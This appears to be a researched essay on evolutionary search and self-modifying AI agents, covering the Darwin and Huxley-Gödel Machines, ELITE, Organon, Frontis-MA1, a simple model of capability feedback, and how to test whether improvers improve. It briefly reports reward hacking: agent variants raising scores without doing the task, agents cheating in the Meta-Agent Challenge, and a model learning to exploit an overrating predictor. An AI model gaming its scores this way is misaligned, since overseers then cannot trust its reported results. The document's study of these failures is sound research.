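Every step of this process relies on a score that a computer can calculate. Language models often make plausible mistakes, and AlphaEvolve can tolerate them because it runs each program and discards those that fail. It is easy to check that no three points in a cap set lie on a line, even if the set was hard to find. Novikov and colleagues consider the need for an automatic test to be AlphaEvolve's main limitation. It excludes many problems in the natural sciences, where someone has to run an experiment to learn whether an idea works.

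Even when a computer can calculate the score, people have to guard against misleading successes. A matrix method that is slightly wrong might pass a loose numerical test, so the researchers rounded every number in it to a whole or half number before checking it. To speed up an operation in Gemini's training, they evolved the program on half of the real examples and tested it on the other half. They let AlphaEvolve change only how the work was divided up, so no proposal could alter the mathematics. The data-centre formula likewise ranks only machines that another part of the system has already determined can run the job.

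These precautions address the problem seen in GenProg, where a program earned a perfect score by returning an empty list instead of sorting. A language model doesn't remove that problem and may even find some loopholes faster than random mutation would, because its training code includes many shortcuts and tests.

A score that rewards only complete solutions gives the search no guidance before the first success. Xu and colleagues try to solve this by having the language model divide the task into smaller goals, each with its own test. Candidates that meet some of these goals are rewarded. This resembles the rewards for simpler functions that allowed EQU to evolve, except that a model chooses the intermediate steps. On some tasks, the model also writes the test for the final answer. The search then needs less human help, but an error in the model's test can lead it to reward the wrong candidates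 throughout the run.

AlphaEvolve can also use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity. Grading scientific judgement or general intelligence this way would remove the need for an exact test, but selection would then favour whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it is better. A grader may recognise a better answer than it could write, as people often do, so the search could still get some way beyond the grader's own ability. It could not reliably select for improvements that the grader cannot recognise.

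## Evolutionary search that rewrites its own AI agents

In AlphaEvolve and its predecessors, people write the search algorithm, and the search improves something else. A search that also improved itself might find each gain more easily than the last, which could turn slow progress into a capability jump. Researchers are now testing this on a small scale with self-modifying agents, which are AI agents that rewrite their own code. Most leave the underlying language model unchanged.

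### Waiting for a proof

The idea is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and the utility it should maximise, which takes into account the computing resources it uses. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that switching to it now yields more utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which may include a new proof searcher.

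If the machine leaves its code unchanged, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so a valid proof has to show that making the current rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine never gets stuck in a local optimum, at least as far as can be proved from its axioms.

However, the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named it, showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Even ordinary improvements can't be proved. For example, a tool for running tests may help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on the language model and the task, and nobody can work out from axioms which will happen. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore tested each change instead of requiring a proof.

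### Testing and an archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an evolutionary search whose candidates are coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the code around it, which includes its instructions, its tools and the order in which it works. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The search then went through these steps 80 times:

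1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score improves an agent's chances and a large number of offspring reduces them, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts more, up to 200 for the best agents on one of the two benchmarks.
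4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix faults in real Python projects, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages:

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
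| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The best agent did worse on the full Polyglot benchmark than on the tasks used to find it, which is expected when a search picks the highest of many noisy scores. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) derives how large this effect can be. If a hundred agents would each solve 30% of all possible tasks, luck alone gives their scores on a 50-task test a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, and the best of them will seem about 16 points better than it is. This estimate assumes that each agent's luck is independent, but agents that face the same tasks share some of it, so the real effect is usually smaller. On a 200-task test, the best of a hundred agents that would each solve half of all possible tasks will seem about nine points too good, so luck can't explain a gain of 30 points.

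OpenAI has since judged SWE-bench Verified flawed, partly because some of its tests reject correct solutions. This affects the scores more than the comparison between the two agents, since both used the same language model and faced the same tests. The gains also carried over to a newer language model and another benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the first agent. But some variants raised their score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

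The improvements were sensible and familiar. Later agents could view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest, and have a language model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two weakened versions, and the full version did better than both. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so the search improved the coding agents but not the agent that modified them. This version made progress early and then slowed down. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so a bad change made further progress harder. In the full version's SWE-bench run, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice passed through an agent that scored lower than its parent, and a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded those two agents.

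A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks. The language model, the benchmarks and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same, so the system rewrites a much smaller part of itself than Schmidhuber's machine could.

### Good agents with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores because Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent better at coding is also better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this holds only weakly. The correlations between the scores that guide the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system, SICA, and how well each agent's descendants eventually did were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

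They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of all tests taken by the clade that its members passed. Here is an invented example:

| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Clade as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 of 20 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Agent B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |

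If both agents have the same number of offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine is more likely to pick A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to pick B. The clade estimate correlated with the descendants' eventual success at 0.78 and 0.63. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, because the estimate already includes the results of descendants tested so far.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task. It can stop testing an agent that has failed nine tasks in a row and spend the time on a better one. Its best agent solved 56.7% of the SWE-bench tasks in the experiment, compared with 53.3% for the better of its two rivals, and the search used less than half as much processor time as that rival. The reduction in processor time is clearer than the improvement in score.

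The weak correlation makes a jump harder to predict. A change may make later improvements easier without raising the score, as the early mutations did in the bacteria that later began to eat citrate. The best scores would not look unusual until those improvements arrived.

### Changing the search, the score or the model

Later systems change parts that the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines keep fixed. *Hyperagents* also made the procedure for self-modification editable. Three other systems from 2026 allow the score, the search procedure or the language model to change.

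*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that searches without using benchmark scores. In each generation, a language model reads the agent's code, proposes several improvements and implements each in a separate copy of the agent. It then compares the copies, selects the changes that fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them. Simple automatic checks reject code that doesn't run, but no agent attempts a benchmark task until the search ends.

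ELITE improved its first agent from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, leads of less than one task and less than two tasks, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long. When the researchers removed the automatic checks, performance collapsed.

ELITE is hardly an evolutionary search by the definition used here, because nothing selects the better performers. A language model evaluates the designs by reading them, as an engineer would. This works nearly as well as testing, which suggests that much of the progress in such systems comes from the model's existing knowledge of good agents. Schmidhuber co-authored both ELITE and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, and neither requires a proof.

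Organon, an agent built at Huawei by Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (*Organon*, 2026), rewrites its own search procedure. It runs an evolutionary search for a program that solves a given problem. After each batch of candidates, it examines the record of the search and may change how it picks parents, creates variants, decides which ones survive, or uses its memory and tools. For example, if it keeps working on one lineage with smaller and smaller gains, it can write a tool that measures each lineage's progress and then favour the neglected ones. It can also undo a change that doesn't help.

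Organon did better than the competing search systems on all ten programming-contest problems in one benchmark. Its average score was 20.5% higher than EvoX's, which can change only certain parts of its search. The official scoring method and the number of candidates remain fixed. Organon revises itself while working on a single problem, so these results don't show whether its improvements would build up from one problem to the next.

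*Frontis-MA1* (2026) describes a system that changes the language model itself. Researchers at Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University trained a model to propose better variations in an evolutionary search for machine learning programs. They trained it to draft, improve and repair programs and to combine pairs of them, and rewarded it according to how well the resulting programs worked. On a benchmark of data-science contests, the same evolutionary search reached an average medal rate of 39.4% with the original model and 60.6% with the trained one. A better search raised the trained model's rate to 71.2%.

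Training with gradient descent, rather than evolutionary search itself, raised the search's performance from 39.4% to 60.6%. There was only one round of this training, and the researchers don't claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system improves the process that produces its successors.

The table shows which parts can change in each system:

| System | What the search improves | Language model | Score | Search procedure |
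|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | An agent's code | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| ELITE | An agent's code | Fixed | None during the run | Fixed |
| Organon | Solutions to one problem | Fixed | Fixed | Changes |
| Frontis-MA1 | Machine learning programs | Changes, by gradient descent | Fixed | Fixed |

None of the five changes the model, the score and the search procedure together.

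### A simple model of feedback

Whether self-improvement leads to a jump depends on how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. A simple model assumes that capability, C, grows at a rate proportional to C^a. A more capable system can do more research, which raises a, but further improvements may take more research to find, which lowers it. Let capability start at 1 and grow at first by 10% per year:

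| a | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Capability after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 3.8 |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 400 |

If a is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If a is 1, growth is exponential, as it would be under Chalmers's proportionality thesis if every generation took equally long. If a is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is 20 years when a is 1.5. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit that the model leaves out must slow growth before then.

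The curve for a = 1.5 has no sudden step, but it could still surprise people. Capability reaches 4 after ten years, so it has doubled every five years on average. Someone who expected this to continue would predict a capability of about 14 after 19 years. The actual figure is 400, which that trend would take another 24 years to reach. Someone who noticed that the doublings were getting shorter could have predicted this, but the early data would not have helped much. After five years, capability is 1.56, 1.65 or 1.78 when a is 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and noise in the measurements could easily hide such differences.

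Thorstad's figures for computer chips give a rough idea of how much feedback is needed. If capacity doubled every two years, the 18-fold rise in research effort works out at about 14% more research for each doubling. If AI research became harder at the same rate, a would be above 1 when each doubling of AI capability increased the research done by more than 14%, and below 1 when the increase was smaller. The increase has to be in total research, including any experiments that a cleverer researcher can't speed up, so 14% may be harder to achieve than it seems.

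The same reasoning applies to small savings. Suppose each cycle of AI development makes the next one 1% cheaper, about as much as AlphaEvolve saved in Gemini's training, and a cycle takes three months. The cost of a cycle then halves after 69 cycles, or about 17 years. If each saving also makes the next cycle 1% shorter, the 69 cycles take only 12.5 years. In this case a is 2, and infinitely many cycles would fit into 25 years. But if each saving is only half as large as the one before, the total saving never reaches 2%.

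Even the most favourable of these assumptions makes little difference in the first few years. Saving 1% every three months amounts to about 4% per year, while AI chip performance per dollar improves by 49% per year. Feedback of this size could matter a great deal over decades, but would not produce a jump soon on its own.

### Testing whether the improver improves

To establish that feedback exists, researchers have to show that a system has become better at making improvements, not just that its score has risen. Chen and colleagues give the example of two starting points with the same score, A and B, where any improver gains 0.1 points from A and 0.8 from B. If the old version of an improver starts at A and the new version at B, the new one will look eight times as good, although the two are equally good.

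Researchers can test whether a new improver is better than the old one by giving both identical copies of the same system and the same budget, then comparing their results on fresh tasks. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, evolutionary or not. Of the 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, 26 claimed that the improver had become better, but only four of these had made this comparison.

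The new improver did better in three of the four, and the other had mixed results. In a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised the score by 4.9 points, and the updated one raised it by 7.2 from the same starting point, almost 50% more. This is evidence of feedback, but it doesn't show whether a is above 1, because it leaves out how much harder improvements become as the system gets better.

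The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed modifying agent shows that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two searches soon had different agents to work on, so part of the advantage may have come from those agents. *Hyperagents* (2026) has a similar problem. It concludes that its agents were improving their own ability to improve, partly because they began to measure their performance and keep records for later generations. But when the researchers moved an evolved improver to new problems, they also moved the part that solves the problems, so Chen and colleagues don't count this as a clean test.

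Repetition is rare too. Only 22% of the 90 studies ran the whole process at least twice and evaluated the results independently. In a random sample that people had checked, the share was 14%. Because luck matters so much in evolutionary runs, one success is weak evidence of how the next run will go. Most claims of this kind still lack the evidence they need, although the missing tests don't show that the improvers failed to improve.

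### Feedback in AI research

Better coding agents help with AI research, but a jump in AI as a whole would require feedback across much more of that research. One laboratory measured such feedback in its own work, where AlphaEvolve made a small saving in Gemini's training. Chen and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues' survey of AI systems that improve AI, which finds only limited evidence that the improvements last and compound.

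*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) tested whether AI agents can develop other agents as well as people can. Of 39 combinations of agent and task area, only five did better on average than a human-built agent. Four of the five used Anthropic's strongest models, so the result may change quickly as models improve. The agents cheated in some runs. They worked as engineers do, without a prescribed evolutionary search.

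Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained a model with 27 billion parameters to suggest changes to the design and training of other language models, using reinforcement learning rather than evolutionary search. Measuring the value of a suggestion requires training a language model with the change and checking whether it predicts text better.

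Each of those tests took about 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, even with a small model of 486 million parameters. Reinforcement learning would have needed feedback on 25,600 suggestions, which would have taken about 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. So Lin and colleagues had a second language model predict the results from records of earlier experiments, and ran real tests on only a selection of the suggestions.

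The trained model's suggestions worked better on new tasks than those of GPT-6-sol, a leading OpenAI model. On the most common type of language model, they produced an average gain more than two and a half times as large. Yet 39% of them made the language model worse, down from 70% before training. An improver can evidently learn to make better suggestions, but nobody has yet used this one to improve itself over several rounds.

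The experiment also shows why using predictions as feedback may not remove the bottleneck. During training, the model learned to make suggestions that the predictor overrated, so the predictions became less reliable. With only the original records, the predictor eventually ranked suggestions worse than random guessing, so Lin and colleagues had to keep adding results from real experiments. If this is true of AI research in general, more capable systems will need fewer experiments for each advance, but the time and cost of those experiments will still limit how fast the systems can improve.
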